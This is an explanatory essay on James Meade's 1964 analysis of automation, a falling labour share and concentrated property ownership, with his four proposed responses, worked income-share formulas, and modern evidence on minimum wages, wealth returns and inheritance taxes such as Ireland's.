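# James Meade's four responses to concentrated property: trade unions, the welfare state, property-owning democracy and socialism

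## The problem Meade set in 1964: high output, low wages and few owners

James Meade (1907–1995) was a British economist who worked on unemployment, national accounts, international trade and the distribution of income and wealth. In 1946 and 1947 he headed the Economic Section of the Cabinet Office, the post-war Labour government's team of economists. He shared the 1977 Nobel prize in economics with Bertil Ohlin. Atkinson and Weale (2000), in *James Edward Meade*, trace his politics from advising the Labour Party in the 1930s to joining the Social Democratic Party in the 1980s, and credit him with "radical sympathies, but iron detachment".

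*Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (Meade, 1964) is a short book that grew out of lectures to students in Stockholm in May 1964. In it, Meade asked what a society should do if automation raised output but sent most of the income to a few property owners. Property here means marketable wealth such as land, buildings, shares and bonds, and property income means the rent, interest, dividends and profits it yields, as opposed to earnings from work. Sweden already had progressive taxes on capital gains, personal wealth, gifts and bequests. Meade thought British economists had strangely neglected the whole subject. In his preface, he begged his countrymen not to answer him with "It can't be done."

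### The two functions of a wage

Wages, like other prices, guide the people who pay them. The scarcer labour is, the higher the wage, and the more employers choose products and methods that need less of it. Meade called a use of resources efficient when no rearrangement could make one citizen better off without making another worse off. The efficient wage leads employers to use resources this way with everybody in work, and it equals the extra output that a little more labour would add.

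But a wage is also income, and for most people it is nearly all their income. The wage that puts labour to its best use may be too low for people to live on decently, or may not give them a reasonable share of what the country produces.

Meade wanted the state to manage total demand, help firms to forecast, restrain monopolies and tax nuisances such as traffic congestion. But he argued that even a state that did all this well, or a planning authority that ran the economy directly, would need prices to show what is scarce. He also assumed throughout that monetary and budgetary policy kept everyone employed, so his main worry in the book was what jobs would pay, rather than whether machines would leave people without them.

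### Mauritius

Meade's starkest example was Mauritius, a small island in the Indian Ocean that he had written about in 1961. Sugar made up 99 per cent of its exports and between two-fifths and half of its total output. Rich families, mainly of French origin, owned the big sugar factories and most of the best land, and comparatively poor labourers, mainly of Indian origin, worked the estates. Eliminating malaria in 1946–7 cut the death rate from about 44 to 14 per thousand. The birth rate did not fall, and the population began to grow at 3 per cent a year. Everyone who would be of working age in fifteen years had already been born, so Meade could calculate that the workforce would grow by half in that time.

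Mauritius had so much labour and so little land and capital that the efficient wage was very low. Meade used everyday examples to show how the wage determined whether the method that employed more people was also the cheaper one. The estates could weed the cane fields by hand or partly with imported herbicides. Dockers could carry the sugar aboard ship in bags, or the island could spend heavily on special vehicles, quayside silos and a deeper harbour and load it in bulk. Tea would employ more people per acre than sugar, but Mauritian tea would have to compete with tea from Ceylon and East Africa, where wages were lower.

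Instead, between 1956 and 1959 wages in the sugar industry, which set the pattern for the island, rose by some 45 per cent while the cost of living stood still. Meade found this entirely natural, because the estates were making very good incomes and pushing up wages was the unions' way of getting a share. But the higher wages discouraged employment where the island most needed it. They also threatened investment, because the estates reinvested a large part of their profits and the government taxed those profits to finance much other development.

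He then took the extreme case of a country so overpopulated that, with everyone at work, one more worker would add nothing to output. Efficiency would require a wage of zero. National income would be as high as possible, and all of it would go to property owners.

### Average and marginal product

Meade thought that a rich country could face a milder version of the same conflict because labour's average product differs from its marginal product, a distinction that most discussions of productivity overlook. The average product, which is total output divided by the number of workers, determines how much there is to share out per head. But the marginal product, which is the extra output gained by employing a little more labour, determines the efficient wage.

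Suppose a hundred identical workers, with a great deal of machinery, produce goods worth £100,000 a week, so the average product is £1,000. Production is largely automated, so adding or removing one worker would change output by only £200, the marginal product. No employer gains by paying more than £200 for that worker, and since the workers are interchangeable, competition brings everyone's wage to the same level. Wages therefore total £20,000 a week, and the other £80,000 is property income. The labour share, the part of total income that people receive as earnings, is the marginal product divided by the average product, which here is a fifth.

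Automation, by which Meade meant rapid technical progress with a strong bias towards saving labour, can widen the gap between the average and marginal product of labour. New machines raise output per head where firms install them. But each new machine of a given cost may need so few workers that the new machines together cannot employ both the newcomers to the labour force and the workers whose old machines have been scrapped. The rest must work on equipment that firms had written off as obsolete or in jobs that need no machinery, such as domestic service. Employers will take them on there only at a lower real wage, and in the extreme case the efficient wage falls in absolute terms. In less extreme cases, the marginal product may rise more slowly than the average, and the labour share shrinks year by year.

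Meade called this outcome "possible, though not certain". Under automation, the marginal product of labour could also rise as fast as output per head. He complained that people discussing automation went straight to how everyone would spend their leisure, without asking what would happen if "practically the whole of the output goes to a few property owners".

### What a falling labour share does to incomes

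How much a falling labour share matters depends on who owns the property. If everyone owned the same amount, a shift from wages to profits would not make the distribution of income more unequal. But in Britain the richest 5 per cent owned 87 per cent of personal wealth just before the First World War, 79 per cent in the late 1930s and still 75 per cent in 1960. Income from property was even more concentrated: 5 per cent of the population received 92 per cent of it in 1959. The two figures count slightly different populations, so the gap between them is approximate. Meade attributed the difference to better returns on large fortunes, whose owners have financial advisers and can take risks and spread them.

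To connect ownership with income he used a simple formula:

i = p(1 − q) + lq

Here q is the labour share of income, so 1 − q is the property share. For any group, p is the fraction of all property income that the group receives, l is its fraction of all earnings, and i is its resulting fraction of total income. For the 5 per cent of the population with the largest total incomes in 1959, Meade estimated p at 66 per cent and l at 17 per cent. The 66 per cent is lower than the 92 per cent above because ranking people by total income includes some high earners who own little.

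With q at 85 per cent, roughly where Meade placed Britain, the top 5 per cent receive 0.66 × 0.15 + 0.17 × 0.85, or 24 per cent of all income. If automation lowered q to 75 per cent, they would receive 29 per cent, even if the distribution of property and earnings stayed the same. Each ten-point fall in the labour share adds about five points to their share of income, because they receive 66 per cent of property income but only 17 per cent of earnings.

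Meade's figures stop at 75 per cent. The last column below, added to his figures, applies the same formula to an economy where only a quarter of income comes from work.

| Group, by total income | p | l | i at q = 95% | i at q = 85% | i at q = 75% | i at q = 25% (not in Meade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 47% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 37% |
| Top 5% | 66% | 17% | 19% | 24% | 29% | 54% |
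| Top 10% | 73% | 27% | 29% | 34% | 38% | 62% |

At that point the top 5 per cent receive 54 per cent of all income, and their average income rises from about six times that of everyone else to about twenty-two times. The share of the other 95 per cent falls from 76 to 46 per cent, so total income would have to rise by nearly two-thirds to keep their income from falling. The top group's true share would probably be higher than 54 per cent, because the calculation assumes that the same people stay in the group. As earnings became less important, some high earners would drop out and large owners would replace them, which would push p up towards the 92 per cent.

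These are all incomes before tax, and Meade offered them as orders of magnitude. To estimate q, he started from British tax returns for 1959, which showed property income as only 7.1 per cent of personal income. He thought this a gross underestimate, because the returns left out capital gains, including the rise in share values when companies retain their profits. He added about £1,500 million for retained profits, life-assurance funds, the benefit people get from living in their own homes and certain tax deductions, which brought property income to about 16 per cent. He did not count skills and education as property, though he conceded that part of what trained people earn is a return on their schooling. Counting schooling as property would have shown a larger move away from extreme inequality, because taxpayers had financed a great expansion of free elementary education.

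### Ownership and the labour share in Britain now

Wealth in Britain looks less concentrated than it did in 1960. The Office for National Statistics' *Total wealth in Great Britain* estimates that the wealthiest 10 per cent of individuals held around half of all wealth in 2018–20, compared with Meade's figure of 83 per cent for the top tenth in 1960. The comparison is loose because the modern figure includes private pension rights, which many people of modest means now hold and which Meade's definition of property as marketable assets does not obviously cover.

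The most recent official survey covers April 2020 to March 2022 and measures wealth by household. ONS's *Household total wealth in Great Britain* (2025) reports that the wealthiest 1 per cent of households held 10 per cent of the total, as much as the bottom half. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for complete inequality, was 0.59 for total wealth and 0.87 for financial wealth, meaning savings and investments less debts. These figures need some caution because surveys tend to miss the very rich, and ONS has suspended the accreditation of its wealth statistics over concerns about quality. Dangerfield, Freestone and Arthur (2026), in *ONS updates on Wealth and Pensions*, expect to publish the next round in winter 2027/28.

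Broome and Kanabar (2025) used the same survey in *Before the fall* and found that the richest tenth of households have owned about half of all wealth fairly consistently since the 1980s. Total wealth, however, grew from around three times GDP in the mid-1980s to nearly seven and a half times in 2020–22. A steady share of a much larger total means much larger gaps in pounds. Broome and Kanabar calculate that the gap in average wealth per adult between the top tenth and the middle grew from 38 to 52 years of typical full-time earnings between 2006–08 and 2020–22.

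Meade feared that the labour share would fall. In Britain it did fall for a long time after 1948, but it then rose from 53.8 per cent in 1996 to 59.5 per cent in 2023, with most of the recovery coming between 1997 and 2001 (ONS, 2024). These shares are measured before deducting depreciation, so they can't be compared directly with Meade's 85 per cent. ONS points to the minimum wage, a tight labour market, more graduates and higher employer pension contributions. More than half of the rise between 1997 and 2022 came from the growing weight of service industries, where labour receives a larger share of income. In the United States the labour share has fallen to a record low, as reported in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Sixty years of technical progress have therefore not forced the labour share down everywhere,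 and Meade's problem remains conditional, although ownership is plainly still concentrated.

Economists have filled in part of the mechanism that Meade's formula leaves out. His worked figures hold p fixed while q falls. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) develops a theory in which technology affects the distribution of wealth as well as wages, and automation raises the return on wealth. If owners responded to higher returns by saving and investing until the return fell back to its old level, most of the gains from automation would eventually go to workers. If the return stays higher, owners keep part of the gains, and wages and incomes at the bottom can stagnate. The paper finds that the relevant measures of return have risen over time, and that in its model automation can account for part of the observed rise in inequality.

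### The "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise"

Meade wrote that if automation drastically reduced q, Britain would tend to become a wealthy edition of Mauritius. The automated industries would be extremely profitable but would need few workers. Everyone else would compete for the remaining work at depressed wages, much of it serving the few people with money to spend, and the country would be back to "butlers, footmen, kitchen maids, and other hangers-on". Meade called this the Brave New Capitalists' Paradise and thought it a hideous outlook.

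Meade set out four possible alternatives to an economy with high output, low wages and few owners, and treated the first two briefly because economists already knew them well. A trade union state would hold up real wages through union action or law. A welfare state would tax high incomes to subsidise low ones. A property-owning democracy would spread private property so widely that every citizen drew a good part of their income from it. A socialist state would itself own much of the nation's wealth, whether or not it managed any firms.

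## Leaving ownership as it is: the trade union state and the welfare state

The trade union state and the welfare state, the two responses that Meade treated briefly, both leave property with its present owners.

### The trade union state

Meade objected to a minimum real wage, whether set by unions or by law, mainly because employers with a given stock of buildings and machinery would find fewer workers worth employing.

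He conceded that automation might weaken this objection in the automated industries. Suppose a machine earns £10,000 a week before wages and needs exactly five people to run it, each paid £200. Doubling their pay takes another £1,000 out of the owner's profit, but the owner still needs all five. In most work, the number of workers needed is less fixed. A hairdresser's costs are largely wages, so doubling pay nearly doubles the price of a haircut, and customers come less often. Meade expected personal services to shrink most and the total demand for labour to fall. The outcome would depend on how many jobs the wage floor covered and on whether people shared out the remaining work.

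If the wage floor applied only in some fully automated industries, a lucky minority of workers would have the protected jobs and everyone else would compete for the rest at very low wages. The owners would be richer than both groups. Any workers who lost their jobs in the protected industries because of the floor would move into the unprotected ones and push wages there down further, so part of the protected workers' gain would come from other workers.

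A floor that covered every job would avoid this split, but the government would have to give up full employment. Meade thought British unions were already pushing up money wages faster than labour's marginal product was rising. The government responded by letting total spending grow, so prices rose too. People kept their jobs, but real wages rose no faster than the marginal product. To sustain a higher real wage, the government would have to stop expanding demand and accept some unemployment, which Meade suggested calling technological unemployment.

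The third possibility was to keep the floor and share out the work. The state could limit hours or keep some people out of work (Meade's examples were the young, the old and married women). Unions could also insist that employers use more workers than a job needed, which he compared to the actions of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Meade preferred work-sharing to the other two outcomes because it could raise workers' incomes relative to owners' without creating an underclass or mass unemployment. But he thought it wasteful. People would work less than they wanted to at the going wage, and the floor would stop them from selling each other services at lower prices that both sides would gladly accept.

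### Employers with power over wages

Meade assumes that competition between employers has already raised wages to labour's marginal product. But some employers can pay less than that, because they have few local rivals or because their workers find it hard to move. Such an employer has to raise pay to attract more staff, and it can hold pay down by hiring fewer. Economists call this monopsony, and under it a wage floor can raise employment instead of reducing it.

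Suppose a firm employs ten people at £400 a week. To attract an eleventh it must offer £420, and it must then pay the other ten £420 as well. The eleventh worker therefore costs £620, £420 in wages and £200 in raises for the others. If this worker would add £500 to output, the firm doesn't hire, even though the job would produce more than it pays. If the law sets a minimum wage of £420, the firm has to pay the first ten that much in any case, so the eleventh costs only £420 and gets the job, and both employment and wages rise. With a minimum above £500, the eleventh worker would again cost more than they add.

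Several recent studies fit this account. Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations*, studied American fast-food restaurants over seven years as minimum wages rose to $15 an hour. They compared each affected county with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other counties chosen to match its earlier trends. Pay rose substantially without job losses, which they attribute to monopsony. The size of the monopsony effect is less certain. Jha, Kala and colleagues (2025), in *City Size, Monopsony, and the Employment Effects of Minimum Wages*, point out that minimum wages bind less in large American cities, where pay is already higher. They find that studies which ignore this overstate how much employers' power reduces job losses.

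Britain has tried a high minimum wage across the whole economy. The main rate, the National Living Wage, is now about two-thirds of median hourly pay. The Low Pay Commission (2026), the independent body that advises the government on the rates, judged that recent increases had no significant negative effect on employment. Areas where more jobs pay the minimum generally had smaller falls in employment than the rest of the country. Between 2016 and 2025, the weekly pay of workers on the National Living Wage rose by 20 per cent after inflation, while median weekly pay rose by 4 per cent.

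The British evidence is good, but the effects of the minimum wage are hard to separate from those of other changes. Hospitality has lost more than 70,000 jobs since its peak of 3.5 million in June 2023, but consumer spending was weak over this period, and in April 2025 the government raised employers' payroll taxes at the same time as the minimum wage. Youth employment is a particular worry. Cominetti (2026), in *Is the minimum wage to blame for falling youth employment?*, reports that the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds is almost 6 per cent below its 2019 level, compared with 1 per cent below for people aged 25 to 64. He doesn't think anyone can confidently blame the minimum wage, but he advised the Low Pay Commission against narrowing the gap between the youth and adult rates. The government then raised all rates by 3.9 per cent for April 2027, which takes the adult rate to £13.21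 (Cominetti, 2026, *It's good to be flexible*). The Commission's *Criteria for increasing the National Living Wage target* (2026) models many scenarios for a still higher minimum wage. Most produce small effects on jobs and prices, but some produce far larger ones.

All this weakens Meade's premise for the wage floors that governments have actually set, but much less for the floor he had in mind. Where employers have monopsony power, a floor can raise pay as far as labour's marginal product without reducing employment, but Meade feared that the marginal product itself would be too low. In the earlier example, a hundred workers have an average product of £1,000 a week and a marginal product of £200. If monopsony had held their pay at £160, a floor could raise it to £200 without job losses, but a floor of £500 would still reduce employment unless the machines needed fixed crews. Governments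 set the British floor as a share of median pay, so automation that held down wages in general would hold down the floor too.

### Which jobs firms automate

Meade's crew is fixed only while the firm keeps the machine. When the firm buys the next one, it can choose which jobs to eliminate. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, revised in October 2025, study what happens when some jobs pay more than the same workers could earn elsewhere. Economists call the excess a worker rent. It can come from union bargaining, licensing rules, social norms, or employers who pay extra to keep staff motivated. Higher pay for dangerous or unpleasant work, or for scarce skills, is not a worker rent.

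A firm deciding whether to automate compares the cost of a machine with the wage it pays, so it has the strongest incentive to automate jobs that pay far more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a job pays £135 a day, the worker could produce and earn £100 elsewhere, and a machine to do the job costs £120 a day. The firm saves £15 a day by automating. But the country uses £120 of resources to free a worker who then produces £100, so it is £20 a day worse off.

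To measure this, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the American workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and immigrant status. They estimated the share of each group's work that firms automated between 1980 and 2016 and compared it with the change in the group's wages. Wages fell most among a group's better-paid members, whereas they should have fallen by similar proportions across the group if automation had simply reduced demand for its labour. For every additional 10 percentage points of tasks lost to automation, wages fell by about 16 per cent in the lower part of a group and by 25 to 30 per cent between its 70th and 90th percentiles. The pattern largely remained after adjusting for job quality, which suggests that the better-paid members had lost unusually well-paid jobs.

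On average, the automated jobs had paid about 35 per cent more than the workers' alternatives. The loss of this extra pay accounts for about a fifth of the relative fall in wages among the groups exposed to automation. The cost savings from automation raised American productivity by 3 per cent over the whole period, but moving people out of jobs where their work was more valuable offset 60 to 90 per cent of this gain. The productivity figures depend heavily on the model, which holds the extra pay fixed while firms automate. The measure of automation also depends on the assumption that firms automated only routine tasks.

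These estimates cover worker rents from every source, so they don't isolate the effect of minimum wages or unions. But they suggest that Meade's concession about fixed crews holds better in the short run than in the long run. When workers in an automated industry win high pay, the owner has a reason to design the next machine to run without them, and they then join the competition for unprotected jobs.

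Acemoglu and Restrepo add that monopsony also encourages too much automation. In the earlier example, hiring the eleventh worker cost the firm £620, so it would have preferred a £450 machine that did the same job, even though the worker would have accepted £420. A moderate wage floor, which cuts the cost of that worker to £420, could therefore make firms less eager to automate, though a floor above the marginal product would make them more eager.

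### The welfare state and its tax rates

Even a successful minimum wage may not raise household incomes much. The Low Pay Commission gives several reasons: many minimum-wage jobs are part-time, minimum-wage workers often live with adults who don't work, and benefits fall as earnings rise. A welfare state can pay people according to their household's needs, whether or not anyone in it has a job.

Meade thought such transfers had one "great and decisive advantage" over a wage floor, because wages could stay at the efficient level. An employer who can afford to hire someone at £200 a week keeps doing so, and the state tops up the worker's income. Labour-intensive jobs survive, and nobody has to ration work.

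The first defect Meade saw was that very high tax rates reduce people's willingness to work, save, innovate and take risks. He was sure of this effect but thought its size debatable, and he gave no figures. His income-share formula can be used to estimate the rates involved. If only a quarter of income came from work, the top 5 per cent would receive 54 per cent of all income, compared with 24 per cent on his estimates for 1959. To bring their share back to 24 per cent, the government would have to take an average of about 55 per cent of their income, net of any payments to them. That is nearly 30 per cent of national income, all of it going to the other 95 per cent.

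Incentives depend on the tax on an extra pound, which would be higher than the average rate. One simple scheme would tax all income at a single rate and share out the proceeds equally. The rate would have to be about 60 per cent, and a cleaner working an extra shift would pay it as well as a millionaire. Exempting everyone's income up to three times the national average would spare the cleaner, but the rate above that line would then be roughly 75 per cent.

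These sums assume that total income stays the same however high the tax, which Meade doubted. About nine-tenths of the top group's income would come from property, so the damage from the tax would depend less on whether people at the top work longer hours than on whether owners save, invest or move their money abroad.

### Property as bargaining power

Meade's second objection was that a welfare state could make incomes equal and leave property as concentrated as before. This mattered to him even if the taxes did no harm, because he valued property for more than its income. Someone with capital "can snap his fingers at those on whom he must rely for an income", because he can live on his savings for a while. He can refuse a bad job or fall out with an official. Someone without property needs a constant income, and must get it by working for an employer or by qualifying for help from a public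 authority. So Meade thought unequal property meant unequal power and status, whatever the tax system did to incomes.

The American philosopher John Rawls came to a similar view. O'Neill (2022), in *Social Justice and Economic Systems*, explains why Rawls rejected what he called welfare-state capitalism, even in the generous forms that followed the Second World War. Rawls held that citizens should have fair chances in life and a roughly equal opportunity to influence politics. Under welfare-state capitalism, he wrote, "the control of the economy and of much political life rests in few hands". He also thought that it might guarantee everyone a decent minimum but had no principle for limiting inequalities above that level. To limit them, he proposed the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off.

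Rawls cited Meade whenever he introduced property-owning democracy as an alternative. He also credited Meade with the distinction between using prices to guide resources and using them to distribute income. But O'Neill has found that Rawls was already discussing property-owning democracy in an unpublished lecture of 1951 or 1952, more than a decade before Meade's book. Rawls mainly took the detailed policies from Meade. He also distinguished property-owning democracy from the welfare state more sharply than Meade, who wanted wider ownership to supplement the welfare state, not replace it.

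A defender of the welfare state can reply that a secure legal right to an income also makes people independent. If someone with £10,000 in savings leaves their job and spends £150 a week, the savings last about 67 weeks, while someone with an unconditional right to £150 a week could do the same indefinitely. Meade's complaint about having to qualify for help applies most strongly to benefits that officials can refuse or that depend on looking for work, and much less to a payment that everyone receives automatically. O'Neill himself doubts that welfare states must fail Rawls's tests, and he cites Schemmel's (2015) argument that a universal welfare state on the Nordic model could pass them.

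The strength of this reply depends on how secure the right is. A parliament can cut a payment in its next budget. It can also tax or confiscate property, but taking away what people already own is generally harder. A secure guaranteed income would let a worker refuse a bad employer, but it wouldn't stop a very rich person from buying newspapers or funding political parties. Rawls's objection about political influence therefore still applies unless the state also limits the use of money in politics or taxes large fortunes.

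### Taxing capital income or sharing the capital

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, make a modern version of this comparison for an economy in which AI can do every essential task. The labour share then falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. One policy they examine is a tax on capital income that pays for a universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone. Another is universal basic capital, which gives every citizen a right to a share of the income from capital. People could not sell or accumulate these shares, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

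In their model, redistributing capital and taxing the income from it can leave people with the same incomes. Suppose one of ten people owns capital that yields £100,000 a year and the other nine own none. If the state divides half the capital equally among all ten, the owner receives £50,000 from the half he keeps and £5,000 from his share of the rest. The others receive £5,000 each. If the state instead leaves the capital with him, taxes its income at 50 per cent and divides the revenue equally, he again ends up with £55,000 and the others with £5,000 each.

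The results diverge over time unless the basic income rises with capital income. Suppose the yield doubles to £200,000. The nine shareholders automatically receive £10,000 each, but a basic income fixed at £5,000 doesn't increase until the government raises it. Growiec and colleagues speculate that owners who still held all the capital would lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits. They would also have reason to hide their capital or move it abroad. Shared ownership would weaken these incentives, though governments would probably need to cooperate internationally under either policy.

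The political argument for sharing capital is plausible, but it assumes everyone already has their shares. Owners would have at least as much reason to fight the original transfer as to fight a tax, and the model doesn't cover how a government would win that fight.

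## Spreading private property: the property-owning democracy

Meade began his case for a property-owning democracy by supposing that a magic wand had already divided all property equally, which let him set aside the fight over redistribution. He then asked what life would be like under those conditions.

Since everyone would have an income from property, work would become more a matter of choice. Employers would have to pay very well for unpleasant jobs, because nobody would need to take them to survive. People who preferred uncommercial work could live more modestly on their property income "without starving in a garret". Meade expected acting, ballet, painting, writing and sport to flourish, often on a half-amateur basis. Unlike the servants in his Brave New Capitalists' Paradise, these people would work for others of equal income and status.

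Without a wand, a government would have to spread property gradually, so Meade turned to why it becomes so concentrated in the first place.

### How fortunes grow

Meade compared the percentage growth of small and large properties. If the small ones grow faster, relative inequality falls, even if the gap in pounds widens. The growth rate is

k = S(E + VK)/K

where K is the value of a person's property, V is the rate of return on it, E is what the person earns from work, and S is the fraction of their total income that they save.

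Suppose A and B each earn £1,000 a year from work. A owns £1,000, gets a return of 3 per cent and saves 10 per cent of his income. His income is £1,030, so he saves £103 and his property grows by 10.3 per cent. B owns £100,000, gets a return of 7 per cent and saves 25 per cent of her income. Her income is £8,000, so she saves £2,000 and her property grows by 2 per cent. B saves nearly twenty times as much as A, but A is catching up in relative terms because his earnings are large compared with his property.

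If neither had any earnings, A would save £3 a year and B £1,750. A's property would grow by 0.3 per cent and B's by 1.75 per cent, so the gap would widen from the start. Wages allow small properties to catch up, so automation that destroyed wages would end this catching up.

Even with wages, A would never come close to owning as much as B. If all these rates and earnings stayed fixed for fifty years, the ratio of B's fortune to A's would fall from 100 to about 40. It would then start to rise again, because A's earnings would no longer be so large relative to his property. Without wages, B would own about 205 times as much as A after fifty years.

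Meade was sure that higher returns on large fortunes increased inequality in Britain, though he doubted that a multi-millionaire could get a better return than a millionaire. He was less sure about the effect of saving, because people with high incomes can afford to save a larger fraction of them, but people who already own a lot have less need to save.

Norway taxes wealth, so its tax records show what people own as well as what they earn. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, used twelve years of these records for the whole population. Average returns were about 18 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of net worth than at the 10th, or 10 points after tax. Debt explains some of this, since people who owe more than they own earn negative returns on average. Richer people also take more risk, but some people persistently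 earned higher returns than others even on insured bank deposits, where risk shouldn't matter. Contrary to Meade's guess, returns rose fastest at the very top.

In *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?*, Hubmer and colleagues (2026) followed Norwegian households from 1993 to 2019. Among those aged 50 to 54, long-run returns averaged 1.4 per cent a year for the poorer half and 9.1 per cent for the richest 0.1 per cent. Saving rates were about 10 per cent in the poorer half and between 35 and 85 per cent at the top, depending on age.

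To see what mattered most, they recalculated the fortunes of the richest 0.1 per cent after giving them the saving rates, returns, earnings or inheritances of middling households. For people aged 45 to 64, higher saving rates accounted for 36 per cent of the gap, inheritances for 31 per cent, returns for 28 per cent and earnings for only 5 per cent. This accounting exercise ignores how people would change their behaviour if, say, they inherited less, but it supports Meade's emphasis on saving and returns. It also suggests a limit to what inheritance taxes can do. About a quarter of the richest group had started with debts and received very little from their families, and an inheritance tax wouldn't reduce those fortunes until their owners passed them on.

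Marriage spreads fortunes when rich people marry poorer ones, though Meade noted that the rich mostly marry each other. Large families also spread fortunes more than small ones do, because they divide them among more heirs.

### If machines did all the work

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) apply similar reasoning to full automation. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and get higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because when owners accumulated more machines, each machine became less useful without more workers to run it, so returns fell and wages rose. Once robots and AI can do all the work, extra machines no longer need workers, and this correction disappears. The economy is then in the same position as A and B without wages.

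They expect the difference in returns to persist, partly because many fast-growing companies don't sell shares to the public. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Their main remedy is a progressive tax on capital, coordinated globally so that owners can't escape it by moving their investments. They also favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a "baby bonus" for everyone.

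Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that the labour share would fall to zero only under one of two extreme conditions: machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital keeps growing forever relative to labour. For capital to keep growing this way, each new machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they require, however many machines already exist. Rapid progress raises the earnings needed because it makes machines obsolete quickly. If machines lose 30 per cent of their value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, a new machine must always yield more than 33 per cent.

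Albrecht also argues that taxing capital while people still work would reduce their wages. Savers would finance fewer machines until pre-tax returns rose enough to make up for the tax, and workers with fewer machines would produce less. A global tax would stop owners from moving capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

Albrecht's first argument is a good reason to doubt that the labour share will reach zero, but Meade's problem doesn't depend on that. Albrecht allows that capital's share might reach 70 per cent and, on Meade's 1959 figures, the top 5 per cent would then receive about half of all income. Albrecht treats inequality as a matter of how income divides between workers and owners, leaving aside how many owners there are.

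The argument about wages is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to spread property through taxation. But Trammell and Patel think inheritance taxes discourage saving less than other taxes on capital, because people care less about what they leave to heirs than about what they will spend themselves. About half of what people leave is money they had kept in case they lived longer. Both points favour the kind of tax Meade put first in his programme.

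### Four ways to tax inheritance

Britain in 1964 taxed estates at rates that rose from 1 per cent at £5,000 to 80 per cent above £1 million. But owners could avoid much of the tax by giving their property away before they died, which Meade thought made the tax farcical. He insisted that any serious tax must treat lifetime gifts the same way as bequests. He then compared four factors that could determine the rate.

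| What sets the tax rate | Encourages owners to divide their property? | Encourages them to choose heirs with less? | Discourages heirs from saving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole estate | No | No | No |
| Each bequest | Yes | No | No |
| The heir's existing wealth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The heir's lifetime receipts | Yes | Yes, those who have inherited little | No |

A tax on the whole estate takes the same amount whether the owner leaves everything to one person or to a hundred. If the rate depends on the size of each bequest, dividing the estate reduces the tax. At the 1964 rates, the tax would take 80 per cent of a single bequest of £1 million, but only 6 per cent of each of a hundred bequests of £10,000. But the hundred heirs could all be rich already. An owner could also cut the tax by giving one heir £500,000 now and £500,000 a few years later.

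Basing the rate on the heir's existing wealth deals with both problems, but it penalises people for building up property of their own. If two sisters each inherit £10,000, the one who has saved more pays the higher rate.

Meade preferred a lifetime receipts tax, in which the rate rises with the total a person has received in gifts and inheritances over their life. The tax office would keep a register of what each person had received. Owners could reduce the tax by leaving property to people who had inherited little, but not by splitting a gift over several years. An heir's own savings wouldn't affect the rate.

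Under a lifetime receipts tax, someone who had become rich through business could still pay a low rate on a first inheritance. Meade accepted that a tax based on an heir's existing wealth would equalise property more, but he thought a receipts tax would do less harm to work, enterprise and saving. It would also spare officials from valuing everything an heir owned, although this advantage would disappear if the country already had an annual wealth tax.

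Trusts complicated every version except the tax on the whole estate, because trustees may not decide who benefits until years later. Meade suggested restricting such trusts, taxing the money when someone received it, or charging a high fixed rate at the start.

### Meade's scale

In an appendix, Meade worked out a possible scale of rates:

T = (B + K)/(B + £100,000)

B is the bequest or gift and K is the property the heir already owns. The rate T could not exceed 90 per cent, and the state would waive the first £1,000 of duty.

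If someone leaves £1 million to an heir who owns nothing, the formula gives 91 per cent, so the cap applies and the duty is £900,000. After the £1,000 waiver, the heir keeps £101,000. If the owner instead leaves £10,000 each to a hundred people who own nothing, the rate is 9.1 per cent and each would owe £909, but the waiver cancels this and the whole million passes free of duty.

The scale uses the heir's existing wealth, not the lifetime receipts that Meade recommended in his main text. An heir who had saved £50,000 from her earnings would pay about £4,450 on a £10,000 bequest, and one who had saved £100,000 would pay £8,000. Donors would also have some reason to split gifts over time, because the waiver applies to each gift. A person who owns nothing would pay £2,333 on a single gift of £20,000, but only £818 on two successive gifts of £10,000. A lifetime receipts tax would remove this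 incentive by calculating the duty on the running total of receipts and subtracting what the person had already paid.

### Ireland's tax on gifts and inheritances

Ireland's Capital Acquisitions Tax resembles Meade's proposal. The person who receives a gift or inheritance pays the tax, and the tax office counts what they have received before. From 7 October 2026, people can receive €420,000 from their parents, €44,000 from other close relatives such as grandparents, siblings, aunts and uncles, and €22,000 from anyone else before they pay tax (Revenue, *Capital Acquisitions Tax (CAT) thresholds, rates and aggregation rules*). Each allowance covers everything received from that group since 5 December 1991. The current rate above the allowance is 33 per cent (Wilson, 2026, *Government cuts inheritance tax in Budget 2027*).

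If a woman received €300,000 from her mother in 2010 and inherits €200,000 from her father now, her total is €500,000, and she pays 33 per cent on the €80,000 above the allowance, or €26,400. A tax office can evidently track what people receive over several decades, which answers those who would have told Meade that this was impossible.

But the Irish tax departs from his design in ways that weaken its effect on ownership. The rate is flat, so people pay 33 per cent on everything above their allowance, however much they have received. Since December 1999, Ireland has also totalled receipts from each of the three groups separately instead of adding them together, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Capital Acquisitions Tax (inheritance and gift tax)*. One person can therefore receive €486,000 tax-free by using all three allowances.

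The allowances also favour keeping property in the family. A son who has received nothing before can inherit €420,000 from his parents tax-free. If they leave the same amount to an unrelated young person who has never inherited, that person pays €131,340 in tax. Meade wanted taxes to encourage owners to leave property to people other than heirs who were already well provided for, but Ireland's allowances strongly encourage parents to leave it to their children.

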